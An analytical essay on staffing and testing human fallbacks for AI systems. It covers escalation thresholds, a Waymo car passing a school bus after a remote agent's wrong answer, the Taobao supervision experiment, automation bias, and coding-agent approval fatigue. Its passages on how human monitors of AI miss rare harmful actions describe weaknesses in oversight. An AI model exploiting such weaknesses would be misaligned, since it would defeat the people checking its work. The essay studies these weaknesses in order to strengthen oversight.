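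For each case, a controller looks at the score, the number of cases at the desk and the current state of the software. It then either lets the software decide, at the risk of an error, or sends the case to staff, which costs a fixed amount of labour and lengthens the queue. It aims to minimise total costs over time, with later costs counting for less. The best rule is to escalate when

C(s, r) ≥ H + [V(n + 1, r) − V(n, r)]

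Here s is the risk score, r the state of the software and n the number of cases at the desk. C is the expected cost of a software error, H the labour cost, and V the lowest expected future cost from the present position. The bracketed term is therefore the extra future cost of adding a case to the queue, which Wang and Rachev call the shadow price of capacity. It serves as D in the earlier escalation rule. Because C rises with s, the firm can calculate a threshold score in advance for every combination of queue length and software state, then look it up.

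They derive from this rule that the threshold rises as the backlog grows. An extra case is a greater burden when the queue is already long, so the software should keep some cases that staff would have taken in a quiet hour.

Wang and Rachev also find that the threshold falls when the software degrades, so more cases go to people, but this result needs a further assumption. Worse software increases the losses from errors, which favours escalation, but it also means staff will soon be busier, which makes their time more valuable. They assume that the first effect is always at least as large as the second, at every score and queue length.

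The paper's simulation seems to violate this assumption. An error costs 50 × s² normally and 100 × s² when the software is degraded, so degradation adds no cost when the score is zero. The assumption would then hold only if degraded software never made staff time more valuable. The simulated threshold fell anyway, so the assumption is probably stricter than necessary, but the paper doesn't establish which real desks can rely on the result.

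The third result is that no threshold can make up for too little staff capacity. Once a firm caps the cost of software errors, some cases must go to people whatever state the software is in. If the long-run average of this compulsory work exceeds what staff can do, either the queue grows without end or the firm breaks its own error limit. *Queue & AI* (2026) finds a similar limit in a separate model. Using more AI can't stabilise the queue if tasks need more human attention than staff can give even when AI handles all of them.

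Suppose people at the refund desk must handle 60 cases an hour normally and 180 when the software is degraded. Eight people can clear 80 an hour, so they can keep up in the long run if the software is degraded less than one hour in six. If it is degraded one hour in ten, the average is a manageable 72 cases an hour, but a two-hour episode still leaves a backlog of 200.

The paper has no field data. It assumes that staff are always right and never tire, that cases never expire or leave the queue, and that the controller detects immediately when the software has degraded. The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, since a firm often learns of the problem from complaints.

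The simulation covers 10,000 minutes of content moderation, with ten posts a minute and five reviewers. The rule that adjusts to both the backlog and the software costs 55% less than a fixed threshold, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The fixed rule keeps an average of only 0.22 posts at the reviewers' desk, so it sends them about one post in forty. If the paper's costs are per minute, as they appear to be, an Erlang C calculation suggests that a fixed threshold of 0.3 would cost about 23, less than the supposedly optimal rule's 26.05.

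A rule that follows the backlog but ignores the state of the software is a more informative comparison. Tracking the software as well lowers the cost by only 3.5% relative to that rule, but it reduces severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%. These figures are also weak evidence, given the problem with the fixed threshold, but the argument for raising the threshold as the queue grows doesn't depend on them.

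### When a backlog and worse software arrive together

The event that causes a surge often makes the software less reliable and also lengthens the queue for human help. The software's errors are then a reason to escalate more cases, even though the long queue is a reason to escalate fewer.

At the refund costs used earlier, the shop should escalate a request to staff when the automatic answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a surge raises the cost of waiting from $1 to $10, that threshold rises to 28%. If the software is now also wrong twice as often as its scores indicate, a score of 14% means a 28% chance of error, so the shop should escalate anything scored above 14%. The two adjustments nearly cancel, but a request scored at 13%, which staff would normally have handled, now gets an automatic answer with a 26% chance of being wrong.

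That may be the cheaper choice between the software and the queue, but it serves the customer poorly. Wang and Rachev's controller has no third option, though they recommend turning work away when staff can't handle the compulsory cases. A firm should add that option well before it reaches that point.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The system blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. If no one is available, the firm needs to know which of those cases can go ahead.

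Cases that the fault doesn't affect can stay automated. If a faulty courier update has marked thousands of parcels as lost, the assistant can still answer questions about sizes. Its scores for lost-parcel claims are no longer reliable, so the shop has to sort those claims by facts the fault hasn't corrupted, such as the amount. It could automatically pay claims under $20, up to a daily total that limits its losses. It should postpone larger claims, and it shouldn't let the assistant reject any, since a customer who is wrongly refused may never complain.

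The system should refuse an action when an error would be serious and irreversible and the software may be wrong about that kind of case. For a robotaxi, this can mean not entering a junction. Once the car is in the junction, it is too late for that, so the company has to decide earlier, when it chooses the route or accepts the ride.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

All of these defaults are fallbacks, and Jacob Gabrielson of Amazon argues that engineers should almost never build one. He defines a fallback as a different mechanism that takes over when the usual one fails. It is hard to test because the failures that trigger it are hard to reproduce. It is usually worse than the main system, since engineers would otherwise use it as the main system. Its faults may stay hidden for years until something else goes wrong.

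His main example dates from around 2001, when Amazon's website began showing shipping speeds for every product. The database that held them couldn't handle the site's traffic, so each web server kept copies in a cache. As a fallback, a server whose cache failed queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which needed the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

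A human fallback can fail in the same way when every car or assistant needs it at once.

Gabrielson would rather make the main system more reliable. Alternatives are to return an error and let the program that made the request try again, or to send data out before anyone needs it. Waymo now does something similar to the second by telling its cars which areas have lost power. Gabrielson also suggests running the main system and the fallback all the time and using answers from both, so that engineers notice when either one breaks.

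A firm can't follow the advice to do without a fallback when a feature is unfinished, because people have to handle the cases that the software can't yet. Customers still need answers while the firm improves the software. Gabrielson accepts that some fallbacks are necessary. When an airport's display boards fail, for example, someone has to write the gates on a whiteboard, however badly that works. If a fallback is essential, Amazon uses it as often as possible in normal operation.

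A refund desk that takes 60 cases an hour already meets this condition. Its staff know the tools, and someone would notice a broken hand-off within minutes. Gabrielson's criticism of rarely used mechanisms therefore doesn't apply to the desk's ordinary work.

Daily use tests a fallback only at the daily volume, so a desk that works every day is still untested in a surge. Amazon's database handled some direct queries before the caches failed together, and Waymo's confirmation step worked in smaller outages. A firm rarely orders a whole fleet to pull over, sends a message postponing 200 refunds or stops new rides, so it has to practise these steps.

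### A refund and a dark traffic signal

The table applies these choices to a refund request and to a vehicle approaching a dark traffic signal. "Full load" means that new cases are no longer likely to get an answer before their deadline. The vehicle rules assume good evidence that the software can drive a car through most dark junctions without confirmation. A company that lacks this evidence should keep its cars out of blackout areas. If a police officer is directing traffic, the four-way-stop rule doesn't apply, and a car that can't follow the officer's signals should count as uncertain.

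| | Refund request | Vehicle at a dark traffic signal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal load | The assistant settles low-risk requests. Staff decide the rest within ten minutes. | The car treats the signal as a four-way stop. If uncertain, it requests help before entering the junction, while it can still pull over. |
| Full load | The assistant pays small claims up to a daily total and rejects none. It gives other customers an appointment and suspends the deadline for returns. | The company accepts no new rides in the area. Confident cars cross without confirmation; uncertain ones turn off or pull over before the junction. Agents first help cars that block traffic. |
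| No staff reachable | The same small payments continue. Other requests stay open, and customers hear that no time is available yet. | The company accepts no new rides. Cars finish trips on routes with working signals, or pull over where they block nobody. A car already in the junction leaves as soon as its sensors show a clear path. |

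## Why the person who answers can be wrong

Reaching a person in time doesn't help if the person gives the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped safely and requested help, but the person who responded gave it the wrong answer.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which a remote agent gave a Waymo car the wrong answer. At about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan,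 replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

The preliminary account doesn't give the time between question and answer, or describe the agent's screen, workload or hours on shift. The lights may have been obvious on the video, or too faint to see. The question had two parts (is this a school bus, and are its signals on?), so it's unclear which part the agent meant to answer. The agent may also have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the signals were off. These explanations are guesses, and each would need a different remedy.

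The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Both explanations are less likely because the agent was in the United States. The senator's complaint about licences concerns Waymo's overseas staff, and the network delay to its American centres is short. But a busy agent could still have answered many seconds late.

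Later findings concern the cars more than the agent. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo completed a software fix for school buses in November 2025, but most of the incidents came after it. On 9 November 2026 the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the safety board is also examining a case from 25 March. Only the account of 12 January mentions an agent's answer, so it isn't clear how many of the other violations began with human error.

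The board has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* estimated that the investigation would take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24 months.

### Why the car accepted the answer

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

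The companies' assurance is easiest to believe when the car's sensors can test the advice, as when a Waymo car waited for a cyclist before taking the route an agent had suggested. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact that the car had requested, presumably because its software couldn't establish the fact alone, so the software would also have had trouble noticing that the answer was wrong. The safety board has not explained why the car accepted the answer, but the assurance is probably more reliable for collisions than for mistaken facts.

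A car can still combine the answer with what it already believes. Suppose the software thinks there is a 70% chance that the signals are on, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.7 × 0.02) ÷ (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 4.5%

If agents are wrong 10% of the time on a busy morning, the figure is 21%. Either figure seems too high to justify driving past children when the car could wait a minute instead. A wrong "Yes" would only have delayed an empty car, so the software should require much stronger evidence before acting on a "No" than on a "Yes".

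### Seventeen days at Taobao

The field experiment at Alibaba's marketplace offers much better evidence about how well people step in when an AI system fails. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 of the 647 workers supervised an AI system on the chats it was eligible to handle and dealt with all their other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without it. Alibaba assigned workers to the groups at random, and Wang and colleagues also compared each worker's results with the two weeks before the experiment.

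One algorithm monitored each of the AI's chats for signs of frustration, and another for requests beyond the AI's ability. Either could escalate the chat, and the supervising worker could also step in unprompted.

Across all 680,676 chats, the AI shortened the average chat by about 3% and had no clear effect on ratings. In chats eligible for the AI, average length fell by about 15%, but ratings also fell, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The rate of repeat contacts did not clearly change in the main analysis, but it rose by 2.5 percentage points in the eligible chats when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day. The AI may therefore have solved slightly fewer problems.

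They then matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that workers in the other group had handled from the start. The AI completed only 35% of its chats alone.

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |
| Algorithm escalated a request beyond the AI's ability | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
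| Algorithm escalated a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |

(The paper reads its logarithmic estimates of chat length directly as percentages, such as 64.6% for the first row. The table converts them.)

When a worker took over because the AI had reached the limit of its ability, the worker needed extra time, but the customer was as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat. When the worker took over because the customer was frustrated, customers gave much lower ratings and came back more often. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing. The algorithm typically detected frustration late in the chat, when the customer was already angry, while technical escalations and unprompted takeovers came earlier.

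The researchers also think workers gave up on frustrated customers. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, an account of the research from co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu's school, the Tuck School of Business, calls this "learned helplessness", the belief that effort will make no difference. After taking over from the AI, workers sent frustrated customers an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 in technical cases. They also asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, though they showed as much empathy. These differences are real, but they look too small to explain a drop of almost a full point.

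Pay may have contributed. For chats the AI could not handle, workers earned a rate per chat multiplied by a quality bonus, but for the AI's chats, Wang and colleagues describe payment by volume only. A worker paid only by volume has little reason to spend ten more minutes on a customer who will probably give a low rating.

The comparison also makes the rescues look worse than they were. Alibaba randomized which workers took part, but not which customers became frustrated. The matching paired each customer who later became angry with one whose chat began similarly, for example in the tone of the first message, but who may have stayed calm. Some of the angry customers would have become angry even if a person had handled the chat from the start, so part of the drop in ratings reflects which chats the algorithm selected. Ratings also fell by 0.86 points when the AI finished alone, although those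 customers came back no more often than usual. Many customers apparently disliked dealing with the AI even when it solved their problem.

The experiment tested software from 2024. Nubank's newer assistant, described earlier, escalates frustrated customers early, which the Taobao results support. But the bank reported only how many problems the assistant solved alone, not how well staff handled the rest. The Tuck article also reports that Klarna replaced most of its customer service staff with AI in 2024 and later brought people back.

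Better software could make the average chat that workers take over harder. If the technical escalations at Taobao halved and nothing else changed, the share of escalated chats with frustrated customers would rise from 13% to 20%. Workers would take over fewer chats, but a higher proportion would be the kind that people handled worst.

### Rare mistakes and confident suggestions

People who check a machine's work tend to accept its suggestions even when they have the evidence to reject them. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced radiologists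 fell from 82% to 46%.

The experiment did not vary the workload, so it doesn't show that a long queue makes the bias worse. There is good reason to expect that it does, because forming an independent opinion takes time and accepting a suggestion is the quickest way to close a case. A firm that measures its staff by handling time but not by errors rewards them for accepting suggestions.

Attention also declines when mistakes are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to find target objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If an assistant improves so that its share of bad proposals falls from 50% to 1%, a reviewer who checks 1,000 proposals would, at those miss rates, let through 3 bad ones instead of 35. But each remaining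 mistake is more than four times as likely to get past the reviewer, so it would be wrong to assume in a safety case that the reviewer still catches 93% of them.

People can also become less accurate the longer they work. The radiologists and image labellers described earlier did so within a single morning or session, and a surge may keep people working when they would normally stop.

There is some evidence in the other direction from Taobao, where the AI took work away from people. Workers who had the AI switched away from their own chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other things. Ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points. Workers still had as many chats open at once, so the benefit seems to have come from the background chats being less demanding. The extra attention plausibly explains the higher ratings, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether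 it caused them.

### What a 93% approval rate means

People who review a coding agent's actions can miss a harmful one because most of the actions it proposes are harmless. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. It warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

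A 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users approve prompts without reading them. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 prompts, ten of them for harmful actions, and the user approves 930. A careful user would refuse all ten, along with 60 harmless but unnecessary actions. A user who clicked without reading might approve nine of the ten and still have the same approval rate. To tell these users apart, a firm has to know how often they refuse the actions they should refuse.

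Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Some of them had apparently stopped approving every step and instead watched the work, interrupting when it went wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, provided the agent doesn't do anything irreversible before they notice.

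### Twice as many code changes

Heavier use of AI does not seem to always damage people's judgement, even where it increases the amount of work to review. He and colleagues (2026) followed 802 software developers whose output of code changes doubled. The share of changes merged (accepted into the main code) stayed flat, as did the share later reverted (undone).

This is evidence that review did not collapse. If reviewers had started approving everything, the merge rate should have risen, and if they had let through much more broken code, the revert rate should probably have risen too.

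Code quality could still have declined somewhat while the merge and revert rates stayed flat. If the code got worse and the reviewers got less strict, the two changes could cancel out in the merge rate. The revert rate also misses some faults, because developers often repair a fault with another change instead of undoing the whole original, and a security weakness may go unnoticed for years. Even at a constant revert rate, a team that merges more changes has more failures. If a team used to merge 80 changes a month and revert two, and it now merges 160, it reverts four, and someone has to deal with the two extra failures.

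Code review also differs from a remote-assistance desk. Automated tests catch many faults before or after a person looks, and a change can usually wait until the next day. The result is therefore weak evidence about an agent who has seconds to answer a question about a school bus. A stronger test of review quality would be to give experienced reviewers a random sample of old and new changes, without telling them which are which, and count the faults they find.

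### Losing the skill

When software handles most cases, people get less practice at them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations performed without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards.

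These doctors had each performed more than 2,000 examinations, so the decline did not come from poor training. But the comparison was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. The doctors also had the AI's help on other days, whereas staff at a refund desk may stop seeing easy cases altogether. Wang and colleagues say that people who only supervise an AI might lose skills, but their 17-day experiment was too short to measure this.

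### Matching remedies to mistakes

When a person misunderstands the case, the obvious remedy is to give them better information at the handover. For a school bus, the software could show separate questions about whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether its lights are flashing and whether its stop arms are out. It could also highlight the relevant part of the video and offer "can't tell" as an answer, which would keep the car where it is. According to Interiano, Aurora's investigations of its specialists' errors can lead to changes in the tool. That makes more sense than always retraining the person. There is still only indirect evidence that clearer questions would prevent errors like the one in Austin.

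At Taobao, workers took over inside the same chat and could look back at the conversation, but they still did badly with customers who were already angry. Handing those customers over earlier would probably help more than giving workers more information. Earlier handovers would also send staff more chats, including some that the AI would have settled.

A second check is useful for steps that nobody can undo. If two agents each wrongly answer "No" once in 50 cases, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 2,500. In practice both will be wrong more often than that, because they see the same blurred video or the same confusing question. The second agent should answer without seeing the first answer, since people defer to suggestions. The check adds little work if the firm reserves it for a few cases. At the refund desk, a second opinion on three of the 60 cases each hour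 would raise the offered load from 6 to 6.3.

Limiting how many cases each person takes per hour leaves time to think, but it also reduces capacity. The evidence that people become less accurate during long sessions supports limiting continuous work more directly than it supports any particular hourly limit. If each of the eight people at the refund desk could take at most seven cases an hour, they could clear only 56 of the 60 that arrive. The shop would have to hire someone or escalate fewer cases before introducing the limit to avoid a permanent backlog.

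A firm can check whether people are still paying attention by mixing test cases with known answers into the normal queue and recording how many each person gets right. Test cases can also improve attention. In follow-up work published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer rare targets.

Test cases have to be as hard as the cases people get wrong in real work. The image labellers mentioned earlier passed their tests even as their accuracy fell. A firm also needs enough test cases, because someone who gets one case in ten wrong still has a 12% chance of answering all of 20 test cases correctly. The tests take up staff time, so a desk should postpone them during a surge, even though errors may be most likely then.

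Regular practice is the natural remedy for lost skill, and the easiest way to provide it is to let staff handle some cases from start to finish. Wang and colleagues favour this because it keeps expertise broad, but they warn that people who supervise the software alongside their own chats may notice an angry customer too late. Specialist supervisors might step in sooner, but they would spend all day with frustrated people. Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for them. The experiment did not compare the two arrangements, so a firm would have to try both and measure how well its staff handle the cases normally left to the software.

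## What must be shown before relying on the fallback

A firm needs to test its spare staff, clearer questions and earlier handovers before relying on them. A safety case presents the results in three parts. The *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "staff answer 95% of escalated refunds within ten minutes, at up to 66 cases an hour". The *evidence* is measured data, such as four weeks of logs. The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that those weeks included the busiest evenings of the year.

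The argument for relying on a fallback is easy to neglect. Waymo's confirmation requests at dark traffic signals had worked in smaller outages, but those outages were a poor predictor of how the requests would work in the San Francisco blackout.

A safety case for a human fallback needs at least five claims. For each claim, the table gives a test and an invented pass mark for the refund desk, which has eight people and receives 60 escalated cases an hour. A robotaxi company would need stricter pass marks.

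| Claim | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant escalates the cases it should | Replay past failures; check a random sample of requests that the assistant settled | Every serious past failure reaches staff; no serious mistake in 3,000 settled requests |
| A person answers by the deadline at a stated peak | Send the desk a surge with one cause; repeat with one site closed | Staff answer 95% of cases within ten minutes |
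| The answer is good enough | Mix cases with known answers into the surge | No mistakes in 150 cases |
| The safe state limits harm if no one answers | Withhold all answers to many cases at once | Every request stays open, with its deadline suspended, and every customer hears what happens next |
| Someone notices a change that breaks the other claims | Introduce a fault, or remove staff, without warning | Someone with authority acts within eight minutes |

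All five tests should use the same software version and threshold. Otherwise the shop could pass one test by escalating every request and another by escalating almost none.

### Replaying old failures

The shop can test whether the assistant escalates the right cases by giving it every past request that it wrongly handled itself and checking that each one now reaches staff. But developers can pass this test by fixing how the assistant handles those requests one at a time, without making it any better at new ones. Waymo completed a software fix for school buses in November 2025, but its cars illegally passed more buses afterwards. The shop should therefore hide some old failures from its developers and change the details of others, such as the wording or the courier.

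Replaying old cases covers only the failures that someone noticed. To find others, staff can check a random sample of the requests that the assistant settled. If the assistant made a serious mistake in one settled request in 1,000, such as refusing a refund that the law guarantees, a sample of 3,000 would have only a 5% chance of including no such mistakes. A clean sample is good evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Checking 3,000 requests at six minutes each takes 300 hours, and the result holds only while customers keep sending similar requests.

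The number of escalations does not show how safe a system is. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) compares two fleets of identical robotaxis. Only one fleet requests permission to cross the centre line around a stopped vehicle, so it sends far more requests, though both may drive equally safely.

Philip Koopman made a related point about a guideline on remote assistance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, he says frequent requests for help may make a service expensive but are not a safety problem. He sees the danger as a car that fails to request help and is "driving confused without realizing it". He is right about that danger, but requests can also create a safety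 problem when too many arrive at once, as happened in San Francisco, where cars were left blocking fire crews.

### A surge with one cause

According to the Erlang C formula, the refund desk's eight people can answer 95% of cases within ten minutes if no more than 66 arrive per hour, only 10% above the usual 60. The safety case should state 66 cases per hour as the peak the desk can handle and explain what the shop does when more arrive.

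A load test should start from a plausible cause, rather than a number chosen because the desk can handle it. The shop might estimate how many customers would write if its largest courier marked every parcel as lost. If that comes to 180 cases an hour, arriving independently of one another, the desk needs 20 people. If all 180 arrive in the first ten minutes, the last customer waits about 40 minutes even with 20 people. The claim therefore has to specify how fast the cases arrive and for how long.

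Real staff have to take part in the test, because a simulation of the software doesn't measure how quickly people read and decide. The shop can give them copies of old cases while another shift serves customers. Rudin and colleagues also recommend training for overload, because several incidents at once may need a different response than they would one at a time.

A desk can pass this test and still fail in a real surge. Managers who know the test date may put their best people on duty. The copied cases may be easier than the ones a real fault would produce, or the shop may leave customers who gave up waiting out of the results.

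Rudin and colleagues describe another method, in which a company increases the number of vehicles per person until failures appear and then sets its staffing near that limit. It is useful to find this limit, preferably in simulation, but operating near it seems unwise because a desk close to its limit on an ordinary day has little capacity left for a surge.

### Losing half the desk

Suppose the eight people work at two sites, four at each, and one site loses its network connection. The software moves every case to the other site, but the four people there can clear only 40 of the 60 cases that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour. A test that checked only whether the cases moved would still pass.

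Waymo told Senator Markey that it can deploy additional agents when one of its four centres fails. If its 70 agents were spread evenly across the centres (the company hasn't given the split), losing one would leave each remaining agent with a third more work until the extra people arrived. The test therefore has to measure how long they take to arrive. Rudin and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance how long the main site can be down and how quickly an alternate site must reach full capability. They also warn that staff trained on one city's streets may find another city's harder.

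A second site with identical software can fail at the same moment as the first, as the backup did at the British air traffic service NATS. Rudin and colleagues describe cybersecurity centres that configure their sites differently so that one attack is less likely to disable them all. The same approach could protect a support desk against some faulty updates, though it makes the sites more expensive to maintain.

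### Right answers at the busiest hour

Staff who answer correctly in a quiet hour may not do so during a surge, so the load test should include the cases with known answers. The earlier escalation threshold was based on staff getting 2% of cases wrong. If that were their true error rate, they would have only a 5% chance of getting 150 cases in a row right, so a clean run is good evidence that their error rate is below 2%. But the test is harsh, because a team that gets 1% wrong would fail it nearly four times in five. A larger sample that allows a few mistakes would be fairer to staff but would take more of their time.

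An overall score can hide a dangerous weakness. If 2% of a robotaxi desk's questions concern school buses, agents could get every one of them wrong and still score 98%. Any type of question where a mistake could injure someone therefore needs its own pass mark. The refund desk could most easily get a misleading pass by counting polite replies from staff who have no authority to pay. The shop should count a case as answered only when someone has settled it.

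### When nobody answers

To test the safe state, a company has to withhold the human agent's answers. It should test both a cut connection, which the car's software can detect quickly, and a good connection with no reply, where the car may keep waiting for an agent who is busy with other cars.

The number of cars and the length of the wait also matter. One robotaxi can pull over at a free kerb, but 800 may not all find one. A car that waits safely for ten minutes may eventually run out of battery, as some of Waymo's did in the gridlock of 4 July. A short test with one car on an empty road would miss both problems. Since a company can't stop 800 cars in a real city to see what happens, it can simulate the fleet, test individual cars on a closed course, and stop a few on quiet streets at night to check the simulation. The refund desk is much easier to test, because the shop can leave several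 hundred copied requests unanswered for a day and check that none closes by itself.

The company also has to define a harmless stop. AVSC (2025) published standard terms for the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped. Using these terms makes the results easier to compare, but the company still has to decide which stops count as safe.

Police, firefighters and tow-truck drivers should join some of these exercises, because they have to deal with the stopped cars. AVSC recommends that every developer share a plan for dealing with first responders and make training available. Its revised guidance (AVSC, 2024) includes a checklist.

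A plan doesn't show that anyone will answer the phone. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had independently reviewed its first-responder programme. The review included closed-course tests of whether the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle accident scenes, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). A year later, a San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. In a joint exercise, dispatchers should call the hotline while the remote-assistance desk is handling a surge. The refund desk should practise with its courier and its bank, which would have to correct the records and process hundreds of delayed payments.

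### Eight minutes to notice

In a surge of 180 cases an hour, the refund desk's queue grows by 100 an hour. After about eight minutes, 13 cases are waiting and the next customer will wait about ten minutes. Someone has to notice the surge and start postponing cases before then. An alarm based on the rate of new cases will give more warning than one based on the length of the queue.

An unannounced drill is the fairest way to measure this. A manager might load a faulty courier file into a copy of the system or take two people off the roster, then time the response. Two or three others should know about the drill so they can stop it if a real surge begins. Rudin and colleagues also recommend tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency, but consider them better for qualitative findings than for measurements.

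A team may notice the alarm immediately but still respond too slowly because nobody present has the authority to restrict the service. The drill should run until someone restricts it. Waymo told California's regulator that it has incident managers on duty 24 hours a day and can call on more than 100 specialists at any hour. The useful evidence is how quickly they can suspend rides, which took about 55 minutes during the blackout. Waymo's new alert for dark-signal requests should shorten that time, and a drill would measure by how much.

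Some changes happen too slowly to trigger an alarm. A growing fleet, a new city, a supplier's updated model or the departure of experienced staff can invalidate old test results. The firm should list the changes that require it to repeat the tests, and keep checking whether the claims hold once the feature is in use.

### What the standards and the audit cover

AVSC's practice for remote assistance (AVSC, 2023) defines the job, gives examples of situations that should trigger a request for help, outlines how to handle a request and suggests training. The companies it covers helped write it. Aurora led the work on the definitions, according to Interiano. A newer AVSC practice, published in August (AVSC, 2026), covers the training, qualification and assessment of remote staff, and the human factors that affect their work. AVSC does not describe either practice as setting a staffing level or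 a deadline for answering requests.

One reason may be that the industry does not regard remote assistance as safety-critical. In its view, the car is responsible for driving safely, and the person helps it continue its trip. BSI (2023), the British standards body, likewise excludes urgent safety interventions from its definition of remote assistance. Rudin and colleagues at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, who had support from vehicle companies, instead want companies to treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it doesn't introduce safety risks. The safety case should cover remote assistance if it can affect safety.

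Events in San Francisco and Austin support the stricter view. In San Francisco, the cars could avoid a crash without answers, but they could delay an ambulance or a fire crew while they waited. In Austin, a car passed a school bus because it was given a wrong answer.

Waymo (2025) announced in November that its remote assistance programme had passed a TÜV SÜD audit against AVSC's 2023 practice. The auditors had examined training and working practices and spent several days at a site. In its letter to Markey, Waymo added that the audit covered cybersecurity and whether the agents' work counted as assistance or remote driving. Waymo mentions no test of surges, peak staffing or waiting times in either account. The auditors may have looked at these without Waymo saying so, but they could not have observed a surge if they visited only on ordinary days. The blackout followed within weeks, and nothing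 Waymo had published about the audit gave the city reason to expect that the agents could keep up.

TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety cases. It reviewed documents, interviewed staff and confirmed that the process met an AVSC practice and the international standard ISO 15026-2. The audit is useful because a poor process would make every claim doubtful. But a company can follow a good process and still make a false claim or leave out an important one.

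UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a developer to build a safety case and lists topics the developer must consider. It also calls for independent assessment and for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that would show if a claim is false. These requirements fit the five claims well. The standard doesn't specify how safe a product must be, so whether a company tests its desk with a surge depends largely on what the company claims and how hard the assessor questions it.

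### What the law requires

Laws commonly require a competent person to be available, but they rarely make a firm prove that it has enough of them.

California requires companies that test driverless cars to train their remote staff and maintain a communication link with the cars. The 30-second limit for answering first responders is more useful than a training rule because it applies to how quickly staff answer, but a company can't discover that it has too few people until it breaks the limit in an emergency. The 15-minute rule for customer service has the same weakness.

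California's utilities commission also oversees each robotaxi company's passenger safety plan. In January 2026 Waymo sought approval for an updated plan after receiving permission to serve more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento. The commission separately asked whether companies should have to file a new 30-day attestation when they expand. It had introduced the attestation to ensure that a fleet gained experience on California's roads before carrying passengers. Waymo objected that established operators already have that experience. The objection is reasonable for driving, but experience with a smaller fleet is weak evidence that remote staff can support a larger one. Another 30 days of driving would test their ability to do so only if something went wrong.

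The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to run journeys in which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. The operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey, and be capable of doing so competently. A regulator could use the capability requirement to demand a load test. The Act sets no staffing level and leaves the details to regulations.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough colleagues, but the Act doesn't say so. Article 14 sets a minimum number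 of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two generally have to confirm a match.

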